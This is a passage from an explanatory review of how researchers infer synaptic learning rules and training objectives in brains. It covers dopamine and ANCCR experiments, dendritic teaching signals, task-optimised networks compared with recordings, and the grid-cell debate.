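| xr² − 0.05y | 0.96 | 0.97 | 34% |
| xr − 0.05w | 0.70 | 0.86 | 52% |
| xr² − 0.05xwr | 0.78 | 0.92 | 51% |
| xywr − 0.05r | 0.41 | 0.51 | 84% |

The fit explained behaviour best for the last rule, even though it recovered the weights and activity worst for that rule. For the first rule, increasing the data from 240 to 1,920 time steps raised the share of behaviour explained from 62% to 80% but lowered the match to the weights from 0.78 to 0.64, which Mehta and colleagues suspect was due to overfitting. Predicting an animal's behaviour well is therefore weak evidence that its synapses follow the fitted rule.

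They expect the fitted rule to be unique given infinite data, but their example shows that the kind of data matters too. If a neuron's activity is always 0 or 1, then x and x² are always equal, so replacing one with the other in a rule does not change how well it fits. More trials of the same sort would not distinguish the two rules, but a few with an activity of ½ would, because x² is then ¼.

### How many rules fit equally well

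Ramesh, Confavreux and colleagues (2024) also started from data generated by Oja's rule, but reached a more pessimistic conclusion in *Indistinguishable network dynamics can emerge from unalike plasticity rules*. They used a small neural network as the formula for synaptic change, and trained a second network to tell the resulting activity from the original data. They trained the first network until the second could no longer tell the two apart. The fitted rule reproduced the statistics of the activity, but its weights never settled on the main direction in which the inputs vary, as they do under Oja's rule. Ramesh and colleagues then tried three other forms of the formula, including one that let each synapse depend on the average weight of all the others. Each produced similar activity from different weight changes.

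The editors of the journal *eLife*, which published the work with its reviews, called the evidence incomplete. One reviewer pointed out that the method matched only the activity of the receiving neurons, without checking which inputs had produced it. Many combinations of input and rule can give the same spread of outputs. Mehta and colleagues, by contrast, gave their model the actual inputs and matched the activity at every time step. Recovering a rule also depends on how flexible the formula is. Ramesh and colleagues recovered Oja's rule when they restricted their formula to that rule's two terms. The two studies are therefore compatible, because a rule that can't be recovered from outputs alone can still be recoverable when the inputs are also known.

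The ambiguity is much greater if the researcher knows only what a network can do. In *Balancing complexity, performance and plausibility to meta learn plasticity rules*, Confavreux, Agnes and colleagues (2025) searched for rules that would make a simulated network of spiking neurons respond more strongly to a familiar stimulus than to a new one. They found one rule that changed only the synapses from inhibitory to excitatory neurons, and another that changed only the synapses between excitatory neurons. When both kinds of synapse could change, the search found another solution, with a differently shaped inhibitory rule.

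Even within one type of synapse, some features of the rule are hard to identify. Confavreux and colleagues also searched for rules that kept a network firing at 10 spikes per second. Each rule had one number for the weight change at each spike of the sending neuron and another for the change at each spike of the receiving neuron. In the rules that worked well, when one number was higher, the other tended to be lower. If the two neurons fire equally often, raising one number and lowering the other by the same amount leaves the average of these changes the same, so we can infer little more than their sum from a stable firing rate.

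In *Memory by a thousand rules*, Confavreux, Harrington and colleagues (2025) let four types of synapse change at once and found thousands of sets of learning rules that kept the network stable. They selected the sets only for stability, but nearly all of them also gave the network a simple form of memory, such as responding differently to new stimuli. These sets might not all fit the same recording, because networks with equally stable activity could still differ in other ways that a recording would show.

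*Memory by accident* (2025) explains why. Many different sets of weights keep a network stable, and its past inputs determine which set it reaches. Suppose a neuron is stable whenever two inhibitory synapses have a total strength of 10. One history of stimuli might leave them at 7 and 3, and another at 3 and 7. Both outcomes are stable, but the weights carry a trace of the stimuli that produced them. A neuroscientist who found a circuit that recognised familiar stimuli might reasonably propose that its objective was memory, but the rules in these simulations were chosen only for stability.

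## Evidence about learning rules from recordings of living brains

Nobody knows the learning rule of a living brain, so researchers cannot check an inferred rule against the true one as they can in a simulation. They can compare activity before and after learning and infer a rule from the difference, or look for a signal that a particular rule would need.

### Visual responses to new and familiar images

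Neurons in a monkey's inferotemporal cortex, an area involved in recognising objects, respond differently to new images than to images the monkey has seen thousands of times. In 2015, Lim and colleagues used this difference to infer how the synapses there change. Senn and Sacramento (2015), in *Backward reasoning the formation rules*, explain the steps:

1. Match the responses by rank. Suppose the median response is 10 spikes per second for new images and 8 for familiar ones, while the 95th percentile is 40 for new images and 46 for familiar ones. If learning keeps the responses in the same order, it turned 10 into 8 and 40 into 46.
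2. Convert firing rates into input currents, assuming that the inputs produced by new images follow a bell curve.
3. Attribute the change in input to synapses between excitatory neurons, after correcting for feedback within the circuit.

The result was roughly

Δw ∝ (r_post − θ) × r_pre

where r_pre and r_post are the firing rates of the sending and receiving neurons. The synapse strengthens if the receiving neuron fires faster than a threshold θ and weakens if it fires more slowly. Bienenstock, Cooper and Munro had proposed a Hebbian rule of this form, now called the BCM rule, on theoretical grounds more than 30 years earlier. Most responses are below the threshold, so a familiar image produces less activity overall, but the most active neurons respond even more strongly.

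Lim and colleagues replaced the assumed bell curve with other distributions and still found weakening at low rates and strengthening at high ones. But their simulated network matched the recordings only when they also assumed that the total strength of a neuron's excitatory inputs stays constant. Without that assumption, the simulated responses rose slightly, whereas most of the real ones fell.

The drop in overall activity is not enough to identify the rule. In the simulations of *Manifold transform by recurrent cortical circuit enhances robust encoding of familiar stimuli* (2025), both a general Hebbian rule and the BCM rule reduced the average response to 25 familiar images. In *Mechanisms underlying sharpening of visual response dynamics with familiarity*, Lim (2019) used the additional information in each response's time course to separate changes in recurrent connections (those within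 the area) from changes in the connections that bring signals into it.

The recordings also leave open how quickly θ changes. In the original theory, it slowly follows the neuron's activity. Senn and Sacramento point out that it could instead change within about 10 milliseconds, following a prediction of the neuron's activity made in its dendrites, the branches that receive its inputs. In that case, r_post − θ would be the actual activity minus the predicted activity, and the synapse would be learning to correct errors. The same formula could describe a neuron that becomes selective for certain images or one that learns to predict its own activity, so the study provides hardly any evidence about an objective, though it does provide evidence about the learning rule.

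### A snapshot of the adult visual cortex

Lim and colleagues compared responses at two stages of learning. Using only the responses of an adult animal would be more convenient. Kunin, Nayebi and colleagues (2020) tried this in *Two Routes to Scalable Credit Assignment without Weight Symmetry* with ResNet-18, an image-recognition network that they trained on ImageNet with several different learning rules.

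Backpropagation sends errors backwards through connections that exactly match the forward ones, and no known mechanism in the brain could keep the two matched. The alternative rules use separate backward connections, which stay random in feedback alignment but change during training in the other rules. Backpropagation reached 70.1% accuracy. Symmetric alignment, which pushes the backward connections to match the forward ones, reached 69.8%. Information alignment, which uses only information available at each synapse, reached 67.9%.

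Kunin and colleagues then used regression to predict the time-averaged responses of neurons in two areas of the macaque visual cortex from each network's activity. The fit was about equally good for all the learning rules that had trained the network reasonably well. It was worse only for feedback alignment, but that network had also performed very poorly on the task, so the worse fit may show only that it had learned little.

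Kunin and colleagues suggest that responses in a well-trained system may be largely independent of the rule that produced them. This assumes that the regression would have revealed a difference if there were one. Regression can reweight a network's units freely, which may hide differences between networks, and averaging over time discards the dynamics that Lim used. Nayebi and colleagues' classifiers could distinguish several rules in artificial networks, but they used measurements taken throughout training. Kunin and colleagues trained every network to label the same photographs, so their comparison does not test what the brain's objective is.

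### Dopamine as a reward prediction error

The most thoroughly tested proposal about a learning signal in the brain concerns dopamine, a chemical that neurons in the midbrain release in several other areas. *The Dopamine Prediction Error* (Nasser, Calu and colleagues, 2017) describes the prevailing view that brief changes in the activity of these neurons signal a reward prediction error. This error is the quantity r + γV(s′) − V(s) from the earlier discussion of value functions, and in temporal difference learning it determines how much each value changes.

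Suppose a tone always precedes a drop of sugar water worth 1. This example ignores discounting, treats the wait between tone and sugar as a single step, and assumes the animal corrects its estimate of the tone's value by 20% of each error. On the first trial the tone has no value, so the error is 0 at the tone and 1 at the sugar, and the tone's value rises to 0.2. On the second trial the tone's unexpected arrival produces an error of 0.2, and the sugar produces an error of 1 − 0.2 = 0.8, which raises the tone's value to 0.36. By the eleventh trial the value is 0.89, so the error is 0.89 at the tone and 0.11 at the sugar. If the sugar then fails to arrive, the error is 0 − 0.89 = −0.89.

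As an animal learns that a cue predicts a reward, its dopamine response to the cue often grows, and dopamine often dips when an expected reward is omitted. But different learning rules could produce similar signals.

### Learning backwards from the reward

Jeong, Taylor and colleagues (2022), in *Mesolimbic dopamine release conveys causal associations*, propose that animals wait for a reward and then search their memory for its cause. Suppose a mouse hears ten tones, each followed by a drop of sugar, and also receives ten drops without a tone. Reward follows the tone 100% of the time (the forward probability), but the tone precedes only 50% of the rewards (the backward probability). An animal that stores the backward probability can use Bayes' rule to calculate the forward one. It multiplies the backward probability by the ratio of rewards to tones, which gives 0.5 × 20/10 = 1.

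Their algorithm is called ANCCR (pronounced "anchor"), for adjusted net contingency for causal relations. At each reward, it measures the strength of the memory of a cue and subtracts that memory's usual strength. A positive difference means that the cue precedes rewards more often than chance would explain. In this account, dopamine signals whether an event's causes are worth learning, as they are for a reward or a cue that leads to one.

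In simulations, ANCCR reproduced many of the classic results that had supported the prediction-error theory of dopamine, including how dopamine responses vary with the size and probability of a reward. Jeong and colleagues therefore looked for experiments in which the two theories predict different results. They measured dopamine release in mice with a fluorescent sensor in the nucleus accumbens core, where many researchers believe dopamine signals prediction errors.

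| Experiment | If dopamine is a prediction error | If dopamine follows ANCCR | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Give sugar at random times to mice new to the laboratory | Response to sugar falls slightly with experience | Response rises | Rose |
| Compare short and long waits since the last drop | Weaker response after a long wait | Stronger response after a long wait | Stronger |
| Track the response to a cue as mice learn to lick in anticipation | Response and licking develop together | Response develops first | Response developed first |
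| Lengthen the delay from cue to sugar from 3 to 9 seconds | Response to the cue falls | Little change | No significant change |
| Stop giving sugar after the cue | Response disappears as licking stops | Response persists | Persisted |
| Add sugar between trials | No change, if only the trial itself counts | Response to the cue falls quickly | Fell faster than when sugar stopped |
| Play the cue again before the first cue's sugar arrives | Negative response | Smaller positive response | Smaller positive response |

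Some of these results are harder for the prediction-error theory to explain than others. To calculate a prediction error, a researcher has to assume which situations, or states, the animal distinguishes, because the theory does not specify them. For example, the theory predicts "no change" when sugar is added between trials only if the time between trials is assumed to have no value. If the extra sugar raised that value to 0.3, a tone worth 1 would produce an error of only 0.7, so a prediction-error model could also explain a fall.

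The first experiment leaves less room for this. The error for a completely unexpected reward equals the reward's full value, and expecting the reward can only make the error smaller. Yet the response to sugar grew in every mouse. The theory could still hold if the mice gradually came to value sugar more. Jeong and colleagues reply that the mice licked eagerly from the first drop. That shows they valued the sugar from the start, but not that its value stayed constant.

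### Replies and further tests

Later experiments tested how dopamine changes when a cue no longer reliably indicates the cause of a reward. Garr, Cheng and colleagues (2024), in *Mesostriatal dopamine is sensitive to changes in specific cue-reward contingencies*, report that dopamine is affected by the relationship between a particular cue and a particular reward. They taught rats that two cues led to two different foods, then also gave one of the foods without any cue. The rats became less likely to approach after the cue for that food.

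Qian and colleagues tested more directly whether learning runs forwards or backwards. They added extra rewards that either arrived without warning or followed a second cue. If half of all rewards are extra, the original cue precedes only the other half in both cases, so a simple backward count predicts that the cue's association with reward will weaken equally. A forward-looking animal would attribute the announced rewards to the second cue, but would learn to expect unannounced rewards at any time, which makes the original cue less informative. Unannounced rewards weakened the association more, which Qian and colleagues took as evidence for forward-looking learning.

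*Memory erasure by dopamine-gated retrospective learning* (2026) defends the backward account by arguing that an animal can treat two cues for the same reward as partly interchangeable. When the extra rewards have their own cue, some cue still precedes every reward, and this general association protects the original one. That is a reasonable explanation, since other experiments have found this kind of generalisation, but it gives the backward account some of the flexibility that the choice of states gives the prediction-error theory. To test it, researchers would need to measure separately how much an animal generalises between the cues and use that measurement to predict the size of the effect.

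Burke, Taylor and colleagues (2026) tested a quantitative prediction of ANCCR in *Duration between rewards controls the rate of behavioral and dopaminergic learning*. ANCCR updates the backward association only when a reward arrives, and it must average over the same length of past time regardless of how often rewards come. The amount learned from each reward should therefore be ten times as large if rewards are ten times rarer. In standard temporal difference learning, the amount learned per trial is a free parameter.

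| Average time between trials | Trials before mice began to lick in anticipation |
|---|---|
| 30 seconds | 176 |
| 60 seconds | 94 |
| 300 seconds | 16.7 |
| 600 seconds | 8.8 |
| 3,600 seconds | 3.6 |

When trials were 30 to 600 seconds apart, the mice needed about an hour and a half of training to learn, however many trials that included. The dopamine response to the cue scaled in the same way, appearing after 36 trials in the 60-second group and 3.6 in the 600-second group. The relationship did not hold when trials were an hour apart, where it predicted learning after 1.3 trials.

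Burke and colleagues also ruled out several simpler explanations. Mice given only six trials a day, 60 seconds apart, still learned slowly, so fewer trials per day did not explain the difference. Keeping these mice in the apparatus for another 55 minutes did not speed up their learning much either. Mice in a 600-second group that also received chocolate milk between trials learned about the sugar in 12 trials. If all rewards counted equally, they should have needed about 27, so the relevant interval seems to be mostly the time between rewards of the same kind.

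This is strong evidence about how fast mice learn, but weaker evidence that they learn backwards. Burke and colleagues compared models using the Akaike information criterion, which penalises poor fit and extra parameters, so lower scores are better. ANCCR scored 347.2 and a standard prediction-error model scored 445.5. When they adjusted the prediction-error model so that its learning rate grew with the time between rewards, it scored 352.7. Most of the original gap therefore came from the learning rate rather than the direction of learning, although the adjusted model still needed too much training time at long intervals and did not reproduce the final size of the dopamine response to the cue. Burke and colleagues are from the same laboratory as Jeong and colleagues, so replications by other groups would be valuable.

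Dopamine sometimes rises gradually as an animal approaches a reward. Researchers have interpreted these ramps as the value of the current state, as a prediction error under certain assumptions, or as the animal's causal influence on the reward. In *Mesolimbic dopamine ramps reflect environmental timescales* (2025), the ramps appeared only when the time between trials was short compared with the trial itself, so any explanation of them must also account for this dependence.

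### What dopamine could reveal about the objective

Prediction errors and ANCCR are both ways of learning what leads to reward. Evidence favoring one over the other would help identify the brain's learning rule, but it would not show whether the brain's training objective is reward or something broader.

Costa, Shimbo and colleagues (2025), in *Striatal dopamine signals errors in prediction across different informational domains*, trained rats using sensory preconditioning. In this procedure, an animal first learns that one neutral cue follows another, such as a light after a tone, and only later learns that the second cue leads to food. Before any food was involved, dopamine release in two regions of the rats' brains correlated with errors in predicting the neutral cues. Later it also correlated with errors in predicting reward.

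If dopamine drives learning from both kinds of error, some of that learning resembles self-supervised learning. This conclusion depends on the cues having no value to the rats. It also depends on dopamine having caused the learning, which a correlation in a recording cannot establish.

### Teaching signals for individual neurons

The simplest way to use a prediction error is to broadcast the same number to every neuron. Backpropagation instead gives each neuron its own correction, so a neuron that makes the error larger and one that makes it smaller are corrected in opposite directions. Several theories propose that these individual teaching signals arrive in a neuron's distant dendrites, while the input it is processing arrives near the cell body.

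To recognise such a signal, researchers have to know how each neuron affects the animal's success. Francioni, Tang and colleagues (2025), in *Vectorized instructive signals in cortical dendrites during a brain-computer interface task*, set these effects themselves with a brain–machine interface, as in the simulated cursor experiments. In each of six mice, they chose eight or ten neurons in the retrosplenial cortex and divided them at random into two groups. Activity in the "plus" group turned a striped pattern on a screen towards a target angle, and activity in the "minus" group turned it away. If the pattern reached the target angle within 28 seconds, the mouse received sugar water. Over 14 days the mice improved, mainly by reducing activity in the minus neurons.

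Francioni and colleagues measured activity at two points on each neuron, one near the cell body and one further out on the main dendrite. Events at the two points usually occurred together but varied in relative size. Suppose an event of size 10 near the cell body normally accompanies one of size 8 in the dendrite. If the dendritic event is 9, the difference of +1 from the expected size suggests extra input to the dendrite. A shared error signal would shift this difference in the same direction in both groups of neurons, while individual teaching signals would shift it in opposite directions.

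| Average difference, in standard deviations | Plus neurons | Minus neurons |
|---|---|---|
| While the pattern turned towards the target | 0.005 | −0.14 |
| While the pattern turned away | −0.10 | 0.05 |

The signals went in opposite directions in all six mice. They also did so when the comparison included only neurons whose activity near the cell body was the same in both periods, so the dendritic signals were not just reflecting activity in the cell body. The effect was small, about 0.15 standard deviations.

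In a second group of mice, Francioni and colleagues used light to activate inhibitory neurons that suppress the dendrites. The difference between plus and minus neurons disappeared, and the mice did not learn. In the later part of training they succeeded on 56% of trials, close to the chance level of 50%, compared with 80% for the original mice. In a separate test, the light also cut the rate of events near the cell body by about four-fifths. The researchers recalibrated the task to allow for the changed activity, but such a large disturbance could have prevented learning in ways other than removing a teaching signal.

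The recordings are evidence against the idea that dendrites receive only a shared error signal. They do not rule out the trial-and-error rule from the previous section, in which each neuron combines a shared reward with its own random jitter. The brain could use that rule, which does not need individual signals in the dendrites, while those signals serve another purpose. Francioni and colleagues acknowledge that the signals might help control the pattern from moment to moment instead of changing synapses.

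Even if the signals do guide learning, several rules could produce them. They tracked whether the error was rising or falling, not how large it was, which does not match the usual form of backpropagation. Francioni and colleagues consider their results potentially consistent with target propagation, a family of rules that gives each neuron a target activity instead of an error. *Unsigned temporal difference errors in cortical L5 dendrites during learning*, by Schoenfeld, Kollmorgen and colleagues, reports what seems to be a different signal in the same type of neuron: an error without a sign. On its own, such a signal could determine how much a neuron changes, but not in which direction.

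These results don't identify the objective, because the experimenters defined the error themselves and assumed that the mice were trying to reduce it. Francioni and colleagues also kept the same plus and minus neurons throughout. A stronger test of the teaching signal would change a neuron's role during the experiment. *Functional reorganization of motor cortex connectivity during learning* (2026) describes a suitable task, in which a single neuron controls how close a reward spout moves to the mouse, and the researchers choose a new neuron at the start of each session. If they also recorded from dendrites and reversed a neuron's effect on the spout, a teaching signal specific to that neuron should reverse too, while a signal tied to its usual inputs should stay the same.

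## Comparing brain recordings with networks trained on known objectives

The experiments on dopamine and dendrites took the animal's objective as given, but researchers can try to infer it using task-optimised networks. They train networks on different objectives, present the same images or sounds to the networks and to an animal, and measure how well each network's internal activity predicts the activity of the animal's neurons. If a network trained to name objects predicts it better than one trained to judge distances, that is a clue that evolution or learning shaped the recorded part of the brain for something like naming objects. Unlike in work on efficient coding, researchers do not have to calculate the optimal neurons, because training finds a good solution.

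### Predicting neurons from a network's units

Yamins, Hong and colleagues (2014) established the method in *Performance-optimized hierarchical models predict neural responses in higher visual cortex*. They recorded from 168 sites in the inferotemporal (IT) cortex of macaques viewing 5,760 images. Each image showed an object from one of eight categories, such as boats or faces, against an unrelated background. The objects varied widely in position, size and pose.

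The units of a network do not correspond one to one with neurons. For each recording site, Yamins and colleagues therefore built a synthetic neuron, a weighted sum of the activities u of all the units in a layer:

predicted response = w₁u₁ + w₂u₂ + … + wₙuₙ

They chose the weights by linear regression on some of the images and tested the predictions on others. The score is the percentage of the variation in the site's responses that the predictions explain, adjusted for noise. If the predictions explain 30% of the variation, but the responses are so noisy that even a perfect model could explain only 60%, the score is 50%. The score for a whole area is the median over its sites.

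They first scored thousands of small networks. Among 2,016 with randomly chosen designs, accuracy at sorting the objects into categories had a correlation of 0.55 with the IT score. Among 2,043 found by a search for accurate designs, which used no neural data, the correlation was 0.78. They then built a four-layer network that recognised the objects about as well as people do. Its top layer scored 48.5% in IT, nearly double the best earlier model's score. Its third layer scored 51.7% in V4, which provides most of IT's input, compared with 34.1% for the best earlier model. A list of the correct categories predicted IT much less well and V4 hardly at all, so the match did not come only from neurons that respond to categories.

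Yamins and colleagues concluded that pressure to perform well had directly shaped these areas. The V4 result is impressive because nobody had designed the network's third layer to resemble V4. However, they optimised networks only for object recognition. They showed that networks that recognised objects better also fitted the recordings better, but this doesn't show that networks trained on other objectives would fit them less well.

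The regression step also hides some differences between objectives. Perfect training on squared error and on log loss can produce last layers that are equal up to a linear map, as explained earlier. Regression can absorb that map into its weights, so with enough data the two networks would get the same score for every neuron.

### Networks trained without labels

Early comparisons between objectives favoured object recognition. Khaligh-Razavi and Kriegeskorte (2014) compared 37 models with human and monkey inferior temporal (IT) cortex and concluded that deep supervised models, but not unsupervised ones, may explain its representations. Supervised training fits poorly as an account of development, however, because infants see far fewer labelled objects than these networks need.

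Better unsupervised methods removed most of the difference. In *Unsupervised Neural Network Models of the Ventral Visual Stream*, Zhuang, Yan and colleagues (2020) used contrastive learning, which trains a network to respond similarly to altered versions of one image and differently to other images. These networks predicted neurons in several visual areas at least as well as the best supervised networks. They also produced brain-like activity when the training data came from cameras worn by children. Networks trained on other objectives, such as reconstructing the image, predicting the next video frame or adding colour to grey pictures, did worse. Researchers could therefore use the scores to reject some objectives, but not to choose between supervised and contrastive learning.

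Konkle and Alvarez (2022), in *A self-supervised domain-general learning framework for human ventral stream representation*, also found that networks trained on two different objectives matched human brain scans about equally well. They used the same architecture and images for both, but trained some networks to name objects and others to represent five altered versions of each image similarly to one another and differently from the 4,096 most recently seen images. They fitted each network to the scans by regression, then compared the predicted similarities between images with the measured ones.

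| Explainable variation accounted for | Contrastive, rotated objects | Supervised, rotated objects | Contrastive, everyday objects | Supervised, everyday objects |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Early visual areas | 88% | 82% | 74% | 65% |
| Posterior object areas | 84% | 91% | 47% | 41% |
| Anterior object areas | 94% | 87% | 32% | 28% |

In 56 of 60 statistical comparisons, the contrastive networks fit the brain scans better than the supervised network or not significantly worse. But they were much worse at recognition. When Konkle and Alvarez labelled each test image according to its nearest neighbours in the network's activity, 37.3% of the labels were right for the contrastive networks and 58.8% for the supervised one. Across a wider set of networks with accuracies from 26% to 73%, the more accurate ones did not fit the scans for everyday objects any better, so the correlation between accuracy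 and fit that Yamins and colleagues had found among small networks did not extend to these.

An untrained network also fitted early visual areas about as well as the trained ones did, but not the anterior areas. Konkle and Alvarez ask whether regression has too much freedom to reweight a network's units. Most of their results held without reweighting, but the supervised network then fitted the anterior areas better for rotated objects.

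### Varying objective, architecture and images separately

Publicly available networks usually differ in many ways at once, so one may predict brain recordings better than another for reasons unrelated to its objective. To address this, Conwell, Prince and colleagues started from a set of 224 networks in *A large-scale examination of inductive biases* (2024). They selected groups that differed mainly in one respect and compared how well the networks in each group predicted human brain scans. It made little difference to change the architecture or to replace purely visual contrastive learning with training that matches images to captions. The choice of training images had the largest and most consistent effect.

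Objectives can still matter. An earlier analysis, *What Can 5.17 Billion Regression Fits Tell Us About Artificial Models* (Conwell et al., 2021), found clear differences between tasks, with categorisation and self-supervised learning both ahead of the rest. The two results are compatible if many objectives lead a network to learn a great deal about images, and the scores distinguish these objectives from narrower ones but not from one another.

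Scores also vary when the objective stays the same. In *Disentangling the Factors of Convergence Between Brains and DINOv3*, Raugel, Szafraniec and colleagues (2026) trained networks on a single self-supervised objective and varied their size, the amount of training and the type of image. All three affected how closely the networks resembled the brain. A researcher who compared a large network trained on one objective with a small network trained on another could easily mistake an effect of size for an effect of the objective.

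*Universal dimensions of visual representation* (Chen and Bonner, 2025) helps explain why networks trained on so many different objectives match brain recordings about equally well. Chen and Bonner broke the activity of many networks down into hundreds of thousands of dimensions and measured how often each one reappeared in networks with other designs, tasks and training images. The dimensions that best matched human brain scans were the ones that nearly all the networks shared. Reducing each network to fewer than ten of these shared dimensions hardly changed its similarity to the brain. Most of the measured similarity therefore comes from the dimensions that are least useful for identifying a network's objective.

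The brain may still contain traces of its objective in dimensions that barely affect these scores. *Representation Biases* describes how some features tend to account for more of the variation in a network's activity than others, for example simple features more than complex ones, even when the network computes both. If a simple feature accounts for 90% of the variation in a layer and a complex one for 10%, a measure of overall similarity mostly reflects the simple one, although the complex one might be what distinguishes two objectives.

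A brain region that responds most strongly to faces is weak evidence that the brain had a separate objective for recognising them. The fusiform face area is one such region, and the parahippocampal place area responds most strongly to scenes. In *Self-supervised learning yields representational signatures of category-selective cortex*, Janini and Cichy (2026) found units that preferred faces or scenes in networks trained without any labels. These units also reproduced most of the two regions' other known preferences, such as those for curved shapes or large objects.

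### Other visual areas

Some parts of the visual system seem to be specialised for particular objectives. *Diverse task-driven modeling of macaque V4 reveals functional specialization towards semantic tasks* compares networks trained on many tasks with recordings from two areas of macaque cortex, and links V4 to semantic tasks, which depend on what an image shows. For the dorsal stream, which processes motion, Mineault and colleagues compared networks trained to recognise actions with a network trained to estimate self-motion, the viewer's own movement. According to *STSBench*, they concluded that the dorsal stream is optimised for estimating self-motion.

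*Hierarchical recurrent temporal prediction* proposes a different objective for much the same pathway: predicting the immediate future of the visual input from its recent past. A network trained this way developed many of the response properties seen from the first visual areas up to the motion area MT, and captured them better than the alternatives tested. Both proposals could be partly right, since an animal's own movement causes much of the change in what it sees. To tell the two apart, researchers would need scenes in which a network that estimates self-motion should respond differently from one that predicts the next image.

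### The grid-cell dispute

Researchers studying navigation tried to explain the responses of single cells, which is a more demanding test than a regression score. A grid cell, found in the entorhinal cortex of mammals, fires whenever the animal is at any point of a regular triangular lattice across the floor. Place cells, found in the neighbouring hippocampus, fire in one or a few particular spots. Many researchers think grid cells help with path integration, which is tracking one's position by adding up one's movements. For example, a person who walks three metres north and then four metres east in the dark can use path integration to work out that the starting point is five metres away.

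In 2018, Cueva and Wei trained recurrent networks to path integrate and found units with grid-like responses, though the grids were often square. In *A unified theory for the origin of grid cells*, Sorscher, Mel and colleagues obtained hexagonal grids like those in animals and explained them with a theory of how patterns form. If training on path integration reliably produced grid cells, finding them in an animal would be evidence that path integration was an objective of the circuit.

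Schaeffer, Khona and Fiete (2022), in *No Free Lunch from Deep Learning in Neuroscience*, tested how reliably networks trained to track their position develop grid-like activity. They trained more than 11,000 networks, concentrating on settings close to those that had produced such activity before. Most networks learned to track their position to within 10 cm in a square arena 2.2 m wide, but few contained even one unit with a high score for grid-like activity.

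The form in which a network had to output its position determined whether it developed grids. Grids appeared only when each output unit had a bell-shaped response centred on one spot, roughly like a place cell, and a surrounding ring of inhibition, which real place cells lack. Even then, they appeared only for certain shapes of peak and ring. Networks trained to output coordinates, or bell-shaped responses without the ring, did not develop grids.

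The mathematics of waves explains why the ring matters. Subtracting a wide bell curve from a narrow one gives a peak with a surrounding dip. In one dimension, the strength of this shape at spatial frequency k is proportional to

α₁σ₁ exp(−σ₁²k²/2) − α₂σ₂ exp(−σ₂²k²/2)

where α₁ and α₂ are the heights of the two curves and σ₁ and σ₂ are their widths. Suppose the narrow curve has a height and width of 1, and the wide one is half as high and twice as wide.

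| Spatial frequency k | Narrow curve alone | With the wide curve subtracted |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (the same everywhere) | 1.00 | 0.00 |
| 1 | 0.61 | 0.47 |
| 2 | 0.14 | 0.14 |

According to the theory, training amplifies the strongest frequency in the target outputs. For the narrow curve alone, that frequency is zero, so no repeating pattern forms. With the ring, it is close to 1, which produces a wave that repeats about every 6.5 widths. In two dimensions, three such waves at 60 degrees to one another add up to a hexagonal grid.

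The programmer's choice of target therefore determined both whether a grid appeared and what its spacing was. It also gave each network only one spacing, whereas an animal's grid cells come in several groups, called modules, whose spacings differ by a factor of about 1.4. When Schaeffer and colleagues made the outputs more like real place cells, with several peaks of various sizes, the networks tracked position just as well but had no grid cells.

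Sorscher, Mel and colleagues replied that their original theory already accounted for these results. They reported that grids still appeared when the width of the target changed, and released code in which bell-shaped targets without a ring also produced grids. Their paper *A unified theory for the computational and mechanistic origins of grid cells* still listed as a main finding that networks trained to path integrate develop hexagonal grids if their firing rates cannot be negative.

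Schaeffer, Khona and colleagues (2023) answered with new simulations in *Disentangling Fact from Grid Cell Fiction in Trained Deep Path Integrators*. They pointed out that the reply had tested only target widths from 11 to 13 cm, and found that grids were still fragile between 8 and 20 cm. The new code used a different architecture and randomly silenced half of the relevant units during training. It produced square grids, which disappeared with less silencing or a different learning rate, although the networks still tracked position well. They also disputed the role of firing rates, because preventing negative rates increased square grids as well as hexagonal ones.

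The critics have the better case about what grid cells reveal about the objective. The theory concerns the structure of the target outputs, and Sorscher and colleagues themselves found grid-like units in simple networks that received no information about movement and so could not perform path integration. Most networks that do learn path integration don't develop grids.

A more detailed comparison restores some of the evidence for path integration. *If Grid Cells are the Answer, What is the Question?* (2026), a review of the theories, notes that coding position efficiently is enough to produce hexagonal grids, but not grids whose axes line up. In animals, all the cells in a module share the same spacing and orientation, which is wasteful for a code that only has to represent position but crucial for updating that code as the animal moves. A feature that one objective needs and another penalises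 is a much better clue to the training objective than a feature that both produce. Models produce several modules only when they combine path integration with a nonlinear measure of how well the code represents position. No trained network has yet reproduced the mechanism in the leading hand-built models, which relies on cells that respond to both position and direction.

Regression scores had given no warning of any of these problems. In 2021, Nayebi and colleagues found that networks with the ringed targets predicted the activity of a mouse's entorhinal cortex almost as well as recordings from other mice did. Schaeffer and colleagues suspect that the networks scored well because their activity varied in many independent directions, which gives regression more to work with. They measured this with the participation ratio,

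(Σλ)² / Σλ²

where each λ is the variance in one direction. For ten equal variances the ratio is 10, but if one direction has 91% of the variance and nine others have 1% each, it is only 1.2. Networks with higher ratios had higher scores, and other groups found the same relationship in macaque vision and human hearing. Schaeffer and colleagues caution that the correlation is not strong evidence by itself.

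### Next-word prediction and the language areas

*The neural architecture of language* (Schrimpf et al., 2021) compared 43 language models with brain recordings from people reading or listening. The best models explained nearly all the explainable variation in responses to sentences. Models that were better at predicting the next word also fitted the recordings better, but skill at other language tasks showed no such relationship. The paper proposed that the brain's language system is itself optimised for prediction.

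Antonello and Huth argued in *Predictive Coding or Just Feature Discovery?* (2024) that language models could fit brain scans even if the brain isn't trying to predict the next word. A model has to represent grammar, meaning and topic to predict words well, and any brain area that handles language probably represents them too, whatever its purpose. They compared many kinds of language representation and found that the ability to predict the next word was neither the only explanation of the fit nor the best one. Within a language model, the layers that were best at predicting the next word fitted the brain scans less well than other layers.

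A brain optimised for prediction could have areas that resemble a model's middle layers, so the comparison between layers weakens the prediction hypothesis less than it might seem to. Yamins and colleagues found that the third layer of their network matched V4 better than the top layer did, and they still attributed the match to the objective of the whole network. The comparison between representations is a more serious objection because it offers a different explanation for the correlation on which the hypothesis was based.

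The correlation between how well a model predicts words and how well it fits brain recordings is weaker still in more recent models. *From Language to Cognition* (AlKhamissi et al., 2025) followed language models of eight sizes through training. Their fit to the brain rose mainly as they learned the rules of language, and much less as they later gained knowledge and reasoning ability. Once models became better than people at predicting words, further improvement in prediction no longer correlated with a better fit.

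*Monkey See, Model Knew*, by Conwell, McMahon and colleagues, found that language models trained only on text can use written descriptions of images to predict how the visual cortex responds to those images, in both humans and macaques. Macaques have no words to predict, so next-word prediction cannot be what shaped their visual cortex. The models succeed because the descriptions and the visual neurons both depend on what is in the picture. A language model's good fit to the human language areas might have a similarly indirect cause.

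### Do hard tasks leave only a few solutions?

The philosopher Rosa Cao and the neuroscientist Daniel Yamins defend task-optimised networks with what they call the contravariance principle: the harder a task is, the fewer ways there are to do it. A network can tell a white image from a black one in many ways, but there may be few ways to recognise a thousand kinds of object in any position and light. So if a brain and a network can both do the harder task, they are likely to do it similarly.

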